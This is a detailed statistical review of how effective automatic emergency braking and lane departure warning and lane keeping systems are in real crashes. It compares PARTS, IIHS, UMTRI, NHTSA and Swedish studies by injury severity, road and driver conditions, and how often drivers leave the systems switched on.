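With the correction, PARTS found that AEB reduced rear-end striking crashes by about 46% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. MITRE attributed the increase to advances in the technology. The summary of the November 2025 report gives an increase from 44% to 53%, but its results section gives 45.5% to 51.6%. The results section's figures agree with the January study and are the better ones to use.

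For every 100 striking crashes that unequipped cars would have, the older equipped cars have 54.5 and the newer ones 48.4. The newer cars have about 11% fewer of the crashes that AEB failed to prevent in the older cars. Better sensors and software could plausibly explain an improvement of that size, but differences between drivers could also explain it.

To explain the whole increase, general improvement after 2019 would have to have been faster than PARTS assumed by about 0.05 a year, which means an extra 5% off the ratio of striking to struck crashes each year. This is because the coefficients for the two groups differ by 0.12, and equipped cars from 2021 to 2023 are on average roughly two and a half model years newer than 2019, if the earlier years count for more because those cars had longer to crash. An extra 5% a year would be a sharp acceleration, so a smaller error is easier to believe.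 An extra 2% a year would lower the estimate for the newest cars from 51.6% to about 49%.

Results for the middle group, model years 2018 to 2020, also support a real increase. PARTS found that effectiveness differed among all three groups. If effectiveness had not changed, differences that large would arise by chance less than 0.1% of the time. In the middle group, only the 2020 cars needed the correction, and only for one year, so the rise from the first group to the second depends mainly on direct comparisons of equipped and unequipped cars from the same model year.

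The spread of adaptive cruise control, which might prevent some rear-end crashes before AEB has to act, is an unlikely explanation. Adaptive cruise control became more common, but AEB spread faster. For every 100 cars with AEB, there were 92 with adaptive cruise control in model years 2015 to 2017 and 73 in 2021 to 2023. Some of the early cars with adaptive cruise control had no AEB, so the share of AEB cars that also had it may have fallen less than these figures suggest, but there is no sign that the share rose.

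A change in who owned the cars is harder to rule out. In 2015, AEB was rare, and most people who had it had chosen it or bought an expensive model. By 2023, almost every buyer got it. If the early owners were more careful than other drivers, the 46% estimate is too high and AEB has improved by more than six points, but if they were less careful, it has improved by less.

The increase was larger for crashes with at least a minor injury, from 49.1% to 58.5%. PARTS reports in its results section that this difference is not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but calls it significant in the discussion. For crashes with serious or fatal injuries, the estimate rose from 36.1% to 44.3%, and PARTS says in both sections that chance could explain the change.

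The evidence suggests that AEB has improved modestly, although the size of the improvement depends on the correction. NHTSA wrote in its proposal to delay the rule that the technology has progressed less than expected. Both can be true, because systems can prevent more of the ordinary rear-end crashes than they used to and still fail at the high speeds and in the poor light that the rule covers.

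### The last cars without AEB and the first with it

Researchers could avoid extending a trend over several years by comparing consecutive model years of the same car. If an automaker made AEB standard on a model in 2018, they would compare the 2017 version, which had no AEB, with the 2018 version, which always had it. Buyers could not choose AEB separately, so a preference for safety equipment could not sort them into the two groups as it does when the system is optional. General improvement would also matter less, since with a slope of −0.02 a year, a true reduction of 50% would appear as 51%.

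The comparison works best when a model goes from having no AEB to having it on every car in a single year. If AEB was optional in 2017 and standard in 2018, the researchers could use build records to leave out the 2017 cars that had it. But the remaining 2017 owners would be people who had turned it down, while the 2018 owners would also include people who would have chosen it.

A redesign in the same year is a more serious problem. Automakers have a reason to add AEB during a redesign, because they can build the sensors and wiring into the new design. But the new version may also have better brakes or headlights, weigh more, or attract different buyers. Suppose AEB halves striking crashes and the other changes cut them by a further 10%. The new version will have 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 times as many striking crashes as the old one, and researchers will report a 55% reduction. If the redesign instead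 attracts faster drivers who would have 10% more striking crashes, they will report 45%. Either error is 5 percentage points, almost as large as the improvement that PARTS found between its oldest and newest cars.

Researchers could limit the comparison to models that gained AEB between redesigns, but this would leave fewer crashes to study and perhaps an unusual set of cars. They could also measure how much crashes changed in similar models that were redesigned without gaining or losing AEB, and subtract that change. This would help if the redesigns were otherwise alike.

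Even a perfect comparison of this kind would measure only the version of AEB that a model had when AEB first became standard on it. To find out how many crashes the 2023 system prevents in a model that has had AEB since 2018, researchers would still have to compare the 2023 car with the 2017 one and account for six years of other changes.

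## How much automatic braking prevents, by injury severity and driving conditions

Across model years 2015 to 2023, automatic emergency braking (AEB) reduced rear-end striking crashes by 49.1%, according to PARTS's November 2025 study. This is an average across injury severities and driving conditions. The reduction is larger for crashes with minor injuries, and smaller on curves, on winter roads and among the oldest drivers.

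### Results by injury severity

Police grade injuries on the KABCO scale, where K is fatal, A serious, B minor, C possible and O none. PARTS classifies a crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, including people in the struck vehicle. It calls K, A and B crashes "moderate or worse", although the worst injury in nearly 90% of them is minor (B).

| Worst injury in the crash | Reduction with AEB | 95% interval | Crashes, equipped | Crashes, unequipped |
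|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any or none (all crashes) | 49.1% | 48.5 to 49.7% | 115,223 | 467,498 |
| Moderate or worse (K, A or B) | 55.3% | 53.8 to 56.8% | 8,375 | 37,663 |
| Minor (B) | 57.0% | 55.4 to 58.5% | 7,311 | 32,983 |
| Serious or fatal (K or A) | 41.8% | 36.2 to 46.9% | 1,064 | 4,680 |

The reduction from AEB is greater for crashes with minor injuries than for crashes overall, but smaller for serious and fatal crashes. This is unexpected because AEB can make crashes milder, so the reduction should grow with severity. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the intervals for minor injuries and for serious or fatal ones are far apart. PARTS suggests that AEB is not designed to handle the extreme circumstances behind some of the worst crashes.

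But the low figure for serious crashes depends heavily on the regression. PARTS's January 2025 study, which used almost the same crashes, had 364,432 control crashes of equipped cars and 618,350 of unequipped ones. Those counts give unadjusted reductions of 58% for all crashes, 62% for crashes with moderate or worse injuries, and 61% for those with serious or fatal injuries. The regression lowers the first two figures by less than ten percentage points but the third by about twenty.

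The adjustment may well be right, because newer cars probably protect their occupants better with or without AEB. Most equipped cars are newer, so the raw counts would make AEB look more effective than it is. But an error in the regression could matter much more for the serious-crash estimate than for the overall figure.

### Prevented crashes and milder crashes

PARTS measures injury crashes against control crashes of every severity. An invented example shows what would go wrong if analysts instead looked only at how often a striking crash caused an injury. Suppose equipped and unequipped cars each have 1,000 control crashes:

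| | Striking crashes with injury | Striking crashes without injury | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequipped cars | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Equipped cars | 40 | 460 | 500 |

Equipped cars have 60% fewer injury crashes, relative to the control crashes. The share of striking crashes that cause an injury falls by only 20%, from 10% to 8%. The 20% figure doesn't count injuries avoided because the crash never happened.

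PARTS cannot separate prevention from mitigation because different combinations of the two can produce the same crash counts. Of 100 crashes with injuries and 900 without, AEB might prevent half of each kind and make ten of the remaining 50 injury crashes so mild that nobody is hurt. Or it might prevent 60 injury crashes and 440 others, and make none of the rest milder. Either way, police would record 40 crashes with injuries and 460 without.

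AEB can also make a crash less severe without preventing it, which moves the crash to a different row of the first table. For example, a crash that would have caused a serious injury may be counted in the minor-injury row instead. The 57.0% is therefore the net change in minor-injury crashes, not the share of them that AEB prevented.

PARTS's regression for only fatal crashes was unstable because deaths are few and the model has separate coefficients for 16 states, 10 vehicle classes and many other categories. If a category contains only a handful of deaths, one more or one fewer can change its coefficient greatly. If it contains none, the best-fitting coefficient has no finite value, because the fit keeps improving as the predicted risk approaches zero.

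### Comparison with earlier PARTS and GM studies

In the first PARTS study, Aukema and colleagues also found a 49% reduction overall. The reduction was 53% (51 to 54%) for crashes with an injury and 42% (33 to 50%) for crashes with a serious or fatal injury. Their injury group included possible injuries (C), so the 53% is not directly comparable with the later 55.3%.

The later study only partly replicates the first, because many of the same crashes are in both datasets. But the first study covered 47 million cars, compared with 98 million in the later one, and it adjusted for each car model rather than only for vehicle class. If differences between models of the same class had inflated the later estimate, the first study should have found a smaller reduction.

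UMTRI's studies of GM cars give a wider range of results. In *Field effectiveness of general motors advanced driver assistance and headlighting systems*, Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues (2021) found that forward crash-prevention systems reduced rear-end striking crashes by 20 to 40%, and injury crashes by more. PARTS cites a 2025 UMTRI report on GM's 2019 to 2023 models as further evidence that AEB prevents crashes or makes them less severe.

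In May 2026, UMTRI announced a 57% reduction in injury crashes, based on about 12 million GM vehicles from model years 2020 to 2024 and crash records from 18 states. UMTRI counted K, A and B injuries, as PARTS did for its 55.3%, so the two figures can be compared. The announcement gives no confidence interval, and few cars from those model years lacked AEB. The similar results are only limited confirmation, because PARTS modelled its method on UMTRI's.

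In the PARTS data, automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists had a much smaller effect, reducing crashes that injured them by 8.5%.

### How the effect changes with road, light and driver

To test whether AEB works less well in the dark, for example, PARTS adds an interaction term to the regression:

log(odds of being the striking car) = b₀ + b₁ × AEB + b₂ × dark + b₃ × AEB × dark + control variables

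"Dark" is 1 for a crash at night and 0 for one in daylight. The coefficient b₂ measures how darkness changes the odds for unequipped cars, and b₃ measures how it changes the effect of AEB. The 2022 study found a reduction of 50% in daylight, so b₁ is log(0.50), or −0.69. The reduction in the dark was 42%, so b₁ + b₃ is log(0.58), or −0.54, which makes b₃ about 0.15.

PARTS keeps the interaction only if it improves the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a better fit but penalises every added coefficient. This rule limits false positives but can miss real differences. Aukema and colleagues reported the following reductions, with intervals widened to account for comparing several categories at once.

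| Condition | Reduction with AEB | Reduction in the usual condition |
|---|---|---|
| Dark | 42% (39 to 44%) | 50% (49 to 52%) in daylight |
| Dawn or dusk | 44% (38 to 48%) | 50% (49 to 52%) in daylight |
| Bad weather | 42% (39 to 45%) | 49% (48 to 51%) in good weather |
| Wet road | 44% (42 to 47%) | 49% (48 to 51%) on dry roads |
| Curve | 34% (30 to 38%) | 50% (49 to 51%) on straight roads |
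| Fleet vehicle | 43% (40 to 45%) | 50% (48 to 51%) for retail sales |

The reduction was also lower on roads with low speed limits, at 44% where the limit was 25 to 34 mph and 24% (16 to 32%) where it was under 25 mph. Cars on the slowest streets may have been moving too slowly for their AEB to work. Police in some states also record fewer low-speed crashes, so those in the data may not be representative.

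On a curve, the sensors may fail to detect the vehicle ahead or to identify it as being in the car's path. It is less clear why fleet and retail vehicles differ. The PARTS data show only how the automaker first sold the car, so a former rental car still counts as a fleet vehicle after a family has bought it.

With the larger dataset, PARTS found the same patterns in January 2025. It estimated reductions of 52.3% for drivers under 25, 49.7% for those aged 25 to 64, 42.4% for those aged 65 to 74 and 35.3% for those aged 75 and over. AEB was also less effective for men than for women, and less effective in full-size pickups than in other vehicles. For the heaviest class of pickups, PARTS found no statistically significant reduction.

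Vehicle weight may explain part of the result for pickups. PARTS estimated that AEB was about 4% more effective for each 1,000-pound decrease in maximum loaded weight, even when the heaviest pickups were excluded. It is unclear from the wording whether an extra 1,000 pounds would lower a 49% crash reduction to 45%, if the 4% means percentage points, or to 47%, if it means 4% more crashes among equipped vehicles. PARTS did not know what the vehicles weighed when they crashed, and heavier vehicles also differ in their brakes, uses and drivers.

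The quality of the system matters too. In one NHTSA test, a car travelling at 45 mph approaches a target moving at 20 mph and has to brake without the driver's help. Models that failed this test had a smaller reduction in real crashes than equipped cars overall, as did models that failed NHTSA's tests of added braking force. This is what one would expect if AEB itself prevents crashes, but it is not conclusive, because models without published test results did better than average.

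PARTS found fewer differences between conditions when it examined injury crashes. In crashes with moderate or worse injuries, AEB's effect still varied with light, weather, road surface and curves, but PARTS no longer detected a difference by driver age or speed limit. It detected no differences between conditions in crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Equipped cars had only 1,064 of these crashes, too few to rule out that AEB is much less effective for some drivers.

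### When conditions occur together

PARTS tests the interactions one at a time, so it can attribute the effect of one condition to another. Rain and wet roads are an obvious example. In an invented case, AEB prevents 50% of crashes on dry roads and 40% on wet ones, and the weather itself makes no difference. Suppose that 90% of crashes in bad weather happen on wet roads, compared with 5% of crashes in good weather (counting the crashes that would happen without AEB). An analyst who tests only the weather will find:

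bad weather: 0.90 × 40% + 0.10 × 50% = 41%

good weather: 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 50% = 49.5%

These figures are close to the 42% and 49% in the 2022 study. An engineer might mistake reduced tyre grip in the rain for a sensor problem and try to improve the cameras.

The regression controls for road surface, but this only accounts for how wet roads change the odds of striking another car, not how they change the effect of AEB. To separate weather from road surface, analysts would have to include AEB's interactions with both in the same model. They would then rely on the less common combinations, such as a road that is still wet after the rain has stopped. PARTS has enough crashes to try this for some pairs of conditions, but combinations of four or five would leave very few crashes in each group.

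PARTS also warns that the difference in effectiveness between men and women could come from how they drive or from the vehicles they choose. If men drive more full-size pickups, the lower effectiveness measured in pickups will also lower the estimate for men.

### Trucks and motorcycles

Most rear-end crashes involve two passenger vehicles, and the tests automakers have had to pass have mostly used a target shaped like the back of a car. In January 2025 PARTS reported that AEB was less effective when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, a bus or a truck other than a pickup, although its data included few of these crashes.

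In the IIHS study *Are front crash prevention systems less effective at preventing rear-end crashes*, Cicchino and Kidd (2023) analysed more than 160,000 two-vehicle crashes from 18 states between 2017 and 2021. They compared crashes per registered vehicle year for model versions on which FCW and AEB were standard and versions on which they were unavailable, adjusting for the make, model year and class of the striking vehicle, among other factors. They left out versions on which the systems were optional because they had no lists from automakers showing which individual cars were equipped.

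| Vehicle struck | All crashes | Crashes with any injury | Serious or fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger vehicle | 53% fewer (53 to 54%) | 58% fewer (56 to 59%) | 51% fewer (43 to 59%) |
| Medium or heavy truck | 38% fewer (34 to 43%) | 44% fewer (35 to 51%) | 49% fewer (28 to 64%) |
| Motorcycle | 41% fewer (27 to 53%) | 46% fewer (30 to 58%) | 62% fewer (34 to 78%) |

The differences between passenger vehicles and the other two types are statistically significant in the first column but not for serious or fatal crashes, where the 62% for motorcycles comes from only 66 crashes.

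Sensors may have more trouble detecting trucks and motorcycles. In track tests that Cicchino and Kidd cite, the FCW systems of five recent models warned less often when approaching a truck or motorcycle target than a car. But heavy trucks do more of their driving on interstates, so the cars that hit them may have been travelling faster. The crash data cannot separate the effect of speed from that of the truck's shape.

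Cicchino and Kidd estimate that AEB could prevent over 5,500 more crashes with trucks and 500 more with motorcycles each year in the US if it worked as well for these vehicles as it does for cars. When a passenger vehicle rear-ends another vehicle, the struck vehicle is a truck or motorcycle in about 3% of all crashes but 43% of fatal ones.

Trucks and motorcycles are struck in a larger share of serious crashes, but this explains only a little of why AEB appears less effective against such crashes. They were the struck vehicles in about 17% of the serious or fatal crashes of unequipped cars in the IIHS data. If AEB had the same effect at every severity for each type of struck vehicle, this larger share would lower the overall reduction from 53% to 51%. PARTS found that the reduction was seven points smaller for serious crashes than for all crashes, so most of that difference must have another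 cause.

### Why equipped cars can be overrepresented in some crashes

In a study published in August 2026, PARTS looked for weaknesses in AEB by identifying the kinds of rear-end crashes in which the striking car was unusually likely to have it. Cars with AEB were overrepresented in older drivers' crashes and in crashes on curves and on icy or snowy roads. PARTS treats these as conditions in which AEB might need improvement, but says the study did not directly examine effectiveness.

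Equipped cars may account for a high share of a group's crashes because more drivers in that group own them. Suppose AEB halves striking crashes for everyone, but 80% of older drivers have it and only 20% of younger drivers do. Suppose also that each group would have 100 crashes without AEB. Older drivers then have 40 crashes in equipped cars and 20 in unequipped ones, so 67% of their crashes are in equipped cars. Younger drivers have 10 in equipped cars and 80 in unequipped ones, so their share is only 11%, even though AEB works equally well for both groups.

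To allow for this, PARTS also calculated the share of equipped cars among control crashes. It then divided each share by the average for its crash type and compared the results. This comparison reveals large differences in ownership but does not fully correct for them. In the example, the older drivers' share is 2.0 times the average in striking crashes and 1.6 times in control crashes, which wrongly suggests AEB works less well for them.

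An odds ratio avoids the error. The figures in the last column of the next table come from applying the quasi-induced exposure formula to the shares PARTS published, with no other adjustments.

| Condition | Striking cars with AEB | Struck cars with AEB | Unadjusted reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 20.8% | 37.9% | 57% |
| Driver aged 14 to 24 | 17.8% | 34.3% | 59% |
| Driver aged 75 or over | 31.5% | 44.5% | 43% |
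| Straight road | 20.5% | 37.9% | 58% |
| Curve | 25.4% | 37.3% | 43% |
| Dry road | 20.6% | 38.2% | 58% |
| Wet road | 21.0% | 36.5% | 54% |
| Snow or slush | 27.7% | 33.8% | 25% |
| Ice or frost | 30.5% | 36.0% | 22% |

The overall figure of 57% is higher than PARTS's adjusted estimate of 49%, so the other figures are probably too high too. The differences between the figures are more informative than the figures themselves. Drivers aged 75 and over are more likely to have AEB, but that explains only part of their overrepresentation. If AEB worked as well for them as for everyone else, about 26% of their striking crashes would involve an equipped car, not 31.5%. In 2025, PARTS also estimated that AEB was less effective for this age group.

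Even so, among drivers aged 75 and over, equipped cars have far fewer striking crashes than unequipped ones. Overrepresentation can show that AEB prevents a smaller share of crashes in one condition than in others, but it can't show that AEB doesn't work there. For example, in an earlier study that Cicchino and Kidd cite, equipped cars that struck another vehicle had 61% higher odds of having hit a truck, motorcycle or other special vehicle, rather than a car, than unequipped cars did. Yet AEB reduced crashes into trucks by 38%.

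AEB's effectiveness drops most on winter roads. The data include only 1,944 striking crashes on ice or frost, so the 22% estimate has an approximate interval of 12 to 31%. PARTS warns that regional differences in how many cars have AEB could partly explain the overrepresentation on winter roads. The odds ratio should remove most of that problem because it compares striking and struck cars on the same surface. A large drop in effectiveness is also plausible because AEB cannot stop a car quickly when its tyres have little grip, and snow can interfere with its sensors.

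The explanation for older drivers is less obvious. PARTS suggests that they may more often face situations that AEB handles poorly, such as another car changing lanes into their path. PARTS calls this speculative because the study did not examine what the struck vehicle was doing before the crash.

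## Lane departure warning and lane keeping

Estimates for lane systems vary far more than those for AEB, from about 2% fewer crashes to more than 50% fewer. *Effects of lane departure warning on police-reported crash rates* (Cicchino, 2018) provided the first evidence from passenger cars on US roads. Using police reports from 25 states for 2009 to 2015, Cicchino found that cars with LDW had 11% fewer of the crashes LDW is meant to prevent than similar cars without it.

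### What was left after adjusting for drivers

Six automakers (GM, Honda, Mazda, Mercedes-Benz, Subaru and Volvo) identified which of their cars had LDW as an option. Cicchino counted single-vehicle, sideswipe and head-on crashes, measured exposure in insured time, and analysed the data in two ways.

The simpler analysis compared the number of crashes equipped cars had with the number expected if they had crashed at the same rate as unequipped cars. She calculated the expected number separately for each combination of vehicle series, model year and headlights, then added the results. If she had expected 1,000 crashes and counted 820, for example, the reduction would be 18%. This comparison does not account for differences between drivers. She then ran a Poisson regression, as in her studies of front crash prevention, that also adjusted for driver demographics.

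| Crashes | Simple comparison | Adjusted for driver demographics |
|---|---|---|
| All severities | 18% fewer | 11% fewer |
| With an injury | 24% fewer | 21% fewer |
| Fatal | 86% fewer | Too few to model |

The drop from 18% to 11% means some of LDW's apparent benefit came from who was driving. Equipped cars had 82% as many crashes as unequipped ones before the adjustment and 89% as many after it. Dividing 82 by 89 gives 0.92, so the drivers of equipped cars would have had about 8% fewer of these crashes even without the warning.

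If unrecorded traits, such as how often a person drives while tired, lowered the crash rate by another 8%, LDW itself would have reduced crashes by only about 3%. Cicchino calls the effect of the adjustment modest and concludes that LDW is preventing crashes. She may well be right, but unrecorded differences could much more easily account for an 11% reduction than for the 50% she found for AEB.

The estimate for injury crashes changed less, from 24% to 21%, but it narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

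The 86% figure for fatal crashes is too unreliable to use. It could reflect one fatal crash where seven were expected, or two where fourteen were expected. In the first case, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 20% to over 99%, and one more fatal crash would lower the estimate to 71%. The figure also comes from the simple comparison, which doesn't account for differences between drivers.

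The 86% figure is also higher than LDW could plausibly achieve. *The Safety Potential and Effectiveness of Lane Departure Warning Systems* (Sternlund, 2018) reviews investigators' files on 100 fatal single-vehicle and head-on crashes in Sweden in 2010 and estimates that LDW could have prevented 33 to 38 of them if it had worked every time. About half of the 100 did not begin with an unintentional drift, and some of the drifts happened where LDW would have been little help, such as on slow roads or roads without visible markings. American crashes differ, but probably not enough to make 86% realistic.

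According to IIHS, HLDI found no reduction in insurance claims for the few vehicles that had LDW without front crash prevention. This is weak evidence against LDW, because most of the claims are for minor crashes of all kinds.

### Smaller effects in the PARTS data

Aukema and colleagues studied far more crashes, but only those in which a single vehicle left the road. In their 2022 results, cars with LDW and LKA had 8% fewer of these crashes than cars with no lane system (95% interval 5 to 12%). The reduction was similar for cars that also had LCA, at 9% (4 to 14%). LDW alone had no statistically significant effect.

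The November 2025 report by PARTS used a larger dataset and found smaller effects:

| Equipment | All road departures | Moderate or worse injury | Serious or fatal injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDW alone | 2% (−0.5 to 4.7%) | 5% (−0.7 to 9.4%) | Not significant |
| LDW and LKA | 5.3% (3.1 to 7.4%) | 9.2% (5.1 to 13.2%) | Not significant |
| LDW, LKA and LCA | 4.4% (1.3 to 7.4%) | 10.6% (4.9 to 15.9%) | 12% (0.9 to 21.2%) |

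The estimate for LDW alone is compatible with no effect. Steering seems to help more than a warning, as one would expect, but the difference of about three percentage points is only borderline statistically significant. The estimates show no sign that adding LCA to LKA prevents more road departures.

The fall from 8% to 5.3% for LKA could be partly due to chance, since the intervals overlap, and partly due to the newer cars in the later study. Differences between models of the same class probably did not create a false benefit, because the 2022 study adjusted for each model and found the larger effect.

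The reductions look greater for injury crashes, although PARTS found no statistically significant difference between injury levels. Unlike AEB, lane systems seldom make a crash milder, but a larger effect on injuries could have other causes. Severe departures may happen more often at speeds where lane systems work. Equipped cars may also protect their occupants better in a crash, and the regression may not have fully adjusted for this.

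### How much depends on the adjustment

The regression makes a much bigger difference for lane systems than for AEB. The January 2025 report by PARTS gives the crash counts from which anyone can calculate the unadjusted reductions:

| Equipment | Road departures | Struck from behind | Departures per 100 struck | Unadjusted reduction | Adjusted reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lane system | 133,761 | 586,899 | 22.8 | – | – |
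| LDW alone | 20,530 | 98,405 | 20.9 | 8% | 2% |
| LDW and LKA | 31,408 | 202,283 | 15.5 | 32% | 5% |
| LDW, LKA and LCA | 17,819 | 131,119 | 13.6 | 40% | 4% |

The adjustment lowered the reduction from 58% to 49% for AEB and from 32% to 5% for LKA, so most of the raw difference between cars with and without LKA was not due to LKA. Cars with LKA are newer, and they probably also differ in who drives them and where.

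A fairly small error in the adjustment could therefore produce the whole remaining effect or hide one several times as large. The regression in effect multiplies the odds ratio for LKA by 1.39, raising it from 0.68 to 0.95. If the correct factor were 1.47, there would be no benefit, and if it were 1.30, the reduction would be 11%. The confidence interval of 3 to 8% does not cover this kind of error. The choice of control crash adds to the problem, because cars are rarely struck from behind on the empty roads where many road departures happen.

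PARTS found that LDW alone worked better on roads with speed limits of 65 mph or more, where lane markings tend to be clearer. But the combination of LDW, LKA and LCA worked less well on those roads, and PARTS could not explain why. Systems that depend on the same markings should not show opposite patterns, so at least one result may be due to chance or to differences between drivers.

In the PARTS injury study, all three combinations had smaller effects in fleet vehicles than in retail vehicles. Fleet drivers may switch the systems off more often or respond to them differently. But people who buy their own cars can choose the equipment, and if more careful drivers tend to choose it, that may explain part of the larger effect in retail vehicles.

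### Why other studies find larger effects

Scharber (2024) studied fatal crashes for NHTSA in *Estimating Effectiveness of Lane Keeping Assist Systems in Fatal Road Departure Crashes*. She found that models with lane keeping assist, all of which also had lane departure warning, were 24% less likely to be in a fatal road departure than models without lane keeping assist. She also summarized earlier studies, including one of GM cars by UMTRI and one of Toyotas by Spicer and colleagues.

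The largest estimate comes from a Swedish study of Volvos, *The effectiveness of lane departure warning systems* (Sternlund, Strandroth and colleagues, 2017). Most of the cars with a lane system had LDW rather than LKA.

| Study | System | Crashes counted | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicchino | LDW | Single-vehicle, sideswipe and head-on | 11% |
| Aukema and colleagues | LDW and LKA | Single-vehicle road departures | 8% (5 to 12%) |
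| Spicer and colleagues, Toyota | LDW and LKA | Road departures | 9% (1 to 16%) |
| UMTRI, GM | LDW and LKA | Road departures above 30 mph | 15% |
| UMTRI, GM | LDW and LKA | The same, with moderate or worse injury | 22% |
| Scharber | LDW and LKA | Fatal road departures, with some causes excluded | 24% (2 to 42%) |
| Sternlund and colleagues | LDW or LKA | Head-on and single-vehicle injury crashes on faster roads without ice or snow | 53% (at least 11%) |

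Estimates tend to be larger where researchers counted fewer crashes that a lane system could not have prevented, because those crashes dilute the measured effect. LKA does not work at low speeds. According to Scharber, it started working at 36 mph on average in model year 2023 cars, and at 28 mph in the car with the lowest threshold. A study that includes slow streets therefore counts crashes in which LKA was inactive. This probably matters less for fatal crashes, since 5,178 of the 6,836 fatal road departures in the US in 2022, by Scharber's definition, happened where the speed limit was at least 40 mph.

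Scharber also left out crashes in which the car lost traction or the driver swerved to avoid something. PARTS includes many of these. The narrower definition could explain much of the gap between her 24% estimate and the PARTS estimates, but so could chance, because the lower end of her interval is 2%. She warns that cars with LKA often also have AEB or blind spot warning, which could make her estimate too high. The usual assumptions about control crashes may also fail when researchers study only deaths.

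Leaving out two-vehicle crashes may also matter. Scharber lists two figures from the full report on the 2022 PARTS study, whose authors considered them less reliable: 5% fewer sideswipes between cars going the same way and 8% fewer crashes between cars going in opposite directions. These figures count both cars, so the effect on the car that drifted could be about twice as large, or 10% and 16%, compared with 8% for road departures.

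### The Swedish estimate

Sternlund and colleagues found 1,853 Volvos in Swedish police records of crashes that injured the driver, but only 157 of them had a lane system. They used a form of induced exposure, comparing head-on and single-vehicle crashes with rear-end crashes. For the main estimate, they used only cars with City Safety, Volvo's low-speed AEB, because a difference in braking systems could otherwise have changed the number of rear-end crashes.

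They then limited the head-on and single-vehicle crashes to those on roads with speed limits of 70 to 120 km/h (about 43 to 75 mph) and no ice or snow. In those conditions, the lane systems were associated with 53% fewer of these crashes. The figure was 51% when they used all other crash types as the control instead of rear-end crashes.

The conditions covered 56% of all head-on and single-vehicle injury crashes, and 15% of injury crashes of every type. Sternlund multiplied these shares by the main estimate:

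0.53 × 0.56 = 30% of head-on and single-vehicle injury crashes

0.53 × 0.15 = 8% of all injury crashes

All three percentages are the same number of prevented crashes divided by different totals. The calculation assumes that lane systems prevented no crashes on slow or snowy roads.

The 30% figure is the fairest comparison with the 9 to 11% that PARTS found for moderate or worse injuries, because PARTS included all speeds and road surfaces. Limiting the analysis to certain speeds and road surfaces therefore explains the increase from 30% to 53%, but not the gap between 30% and about 10%. Some of that gap may come from head-on crashes, which PARTS did not count.

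Chance could explain the rest. The lower limit of 11% comes from a one-sided interval, which is less strict than the two-sided intervals in the American studies. A two-sided interval would run from roughly zero to 78%, or from zero to 44% for the broader set of crashes. The Swedish result is therefore compatible with the PARTS estimates and too imprecise to show that Volvo's systems worked better.

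### Drivers who cannot respond

Lane departure warning (LDW) only helps drivers who can respond to it. IIHS researchers examined 631 crashes in which a car drifted out of its lane and found that 34% of the drivers were incapacitated, many of them asleep or ill. An alarm might wake some of these drivers, but others could not respond. If no incapacitated driver responded, LDW would prevent at most 66% of drift crashes.

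Alcohol and drugs are also common in these crashes. Sternlund reports that 12 of the 51 drivers in the Swedish files who drifted before a fatal crash were under the influence. LKA can steer an incapacitated driver's car back once, but the car may drift again a few seconds later. In *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017), IIHS asks whether such drivers could take back control.

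PARTS found no sign that alcohol or drugs changed the effect of any lane system. This is weak evidence that they make no difference, because the overall effect is so small that the difference might be undetectable even if a system did nothing for drunk drivers.

A 2015 study of heavy trucks from 14 US companies, which Sternlund summarizes, found a 48% lower rate of relevant crashes with LDW. Professional drivers may respond more reliably to the warnings. Driver incapacity alone cannot explain why the effect in cars is so much smaller. If half of all road departures began with a drift, and a third of the drifting drivers could not respond, a warning that worked for the other two-thirds would still prevent 33% of road departures, far more than the 2% PARTS found.

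### How often drivers leave the systems on

Many drivers find lane alerts annoying, and the alerts can sound often in normal driving. In 2016, IIHS researchers checked 983 cars from nine manufacturers that owners had brought to dealerships for service. Lane systems were on in only 51% of them, while at least 90% had other crash avoidance features on. In an earlier survey of Hondas, only a third had lane departure warning on.

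The system's design considerably affected whether drivers left it on. Drivers left the warning on in 54% of cars that vibrated and 46% of those that beeped. They were also more likely to leave a system on if it steered than if it only warned. The lane system was on in 86% of the Volvo XC90s, whose drivers had to go through several menu steps to switch it off. In most of the other cars, drivers could press a button.

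Automakers had changed many of these designs by the time of the later IIHS survey, which found lane systems on in 87% of nearly 2,400 cars. More than half of the cars had the control in a menu, and four of the six automakers mainly used vibration or let drivers choose it. Almost none of the cars had a system that could only warn. Steering assistance was on in 76% of the cars, and another 11% had only the warning on.

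These surveys are better evidence than owners' reports, but they show the setting when a car arrived at a dealership, not at the time of a crash. The later survey also covered only the Washington, D.C., area.

### Equipment and use

Because the crash studies also count cars with the system switched off, its effect when on should be larger than the measured one. Suppose a share u of drivers leave LKA on, and LKA prevents a share e of their road departures. If users and non-users are otherwise alike, the rate ratio for all equipped cars is:

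(1 − u) × 1 + u × (1 − e) = 1 − u × e

The reduction among equipped cars is therefore u × e. If half of the drivers leave LKA on, the 5.3% reduction in the PARTS data implies an effect of:

5.3% ÷ 0.5 = 10.6% when LKA is on

If 76% leave it on, the effect is 7.0%. The PARTS cars come from model years 2015 to 2023, when use rose sharply, so the effect under this assumption is probably between about 6% and 11%.

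But drivers who leave LKA on may differ from those who switch it off. Careful drivers may be more willing to put up with the alerts, while people who often drift or change lanes without signalling hear them more often and have more reason to switch them off. Users would then have fewer road departures for LKA to prevent. The formula uses their share of the road departures that would happen without LKA, not their share of the cars. If half of drivers leave it on but would have only 30% of the departures, the effect when on is 5.3% ÷ 0.3 = 18%. If tired or nervous drivers rely on it more, and users would have 70% of the departures, the effect is under 8%.

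*Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies*, the research paper on the 2016 survey, reports that use was lower in cars with more total mileage. If those cars were also driven more each year, the share of miles driven with the systems on was smaller than the share of cars with them on.

Even the correct figure for current users would not show what would happen if everyone left LKA on, because drivers who dislike it might override the steering or ignore the warning. Comparing crashes with LKA on and off would not solve this, because drivers chose their own settings. Drug researchers have a similar problem when some patients stop taking their pills, so they usually compare everyone assigned to the drug with everyone who was not.

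Sternlund suggests that Swedish drivers may leave LDW on more often than Americans do, which is possible. He also suggests that induced exposure, unlike insured time, accounts for actual use. This is mistaken, because both his study and Cicchino's compared cars with and without the equipment, so both included drivers who had switched it off.

### Weak systems or systems switched off

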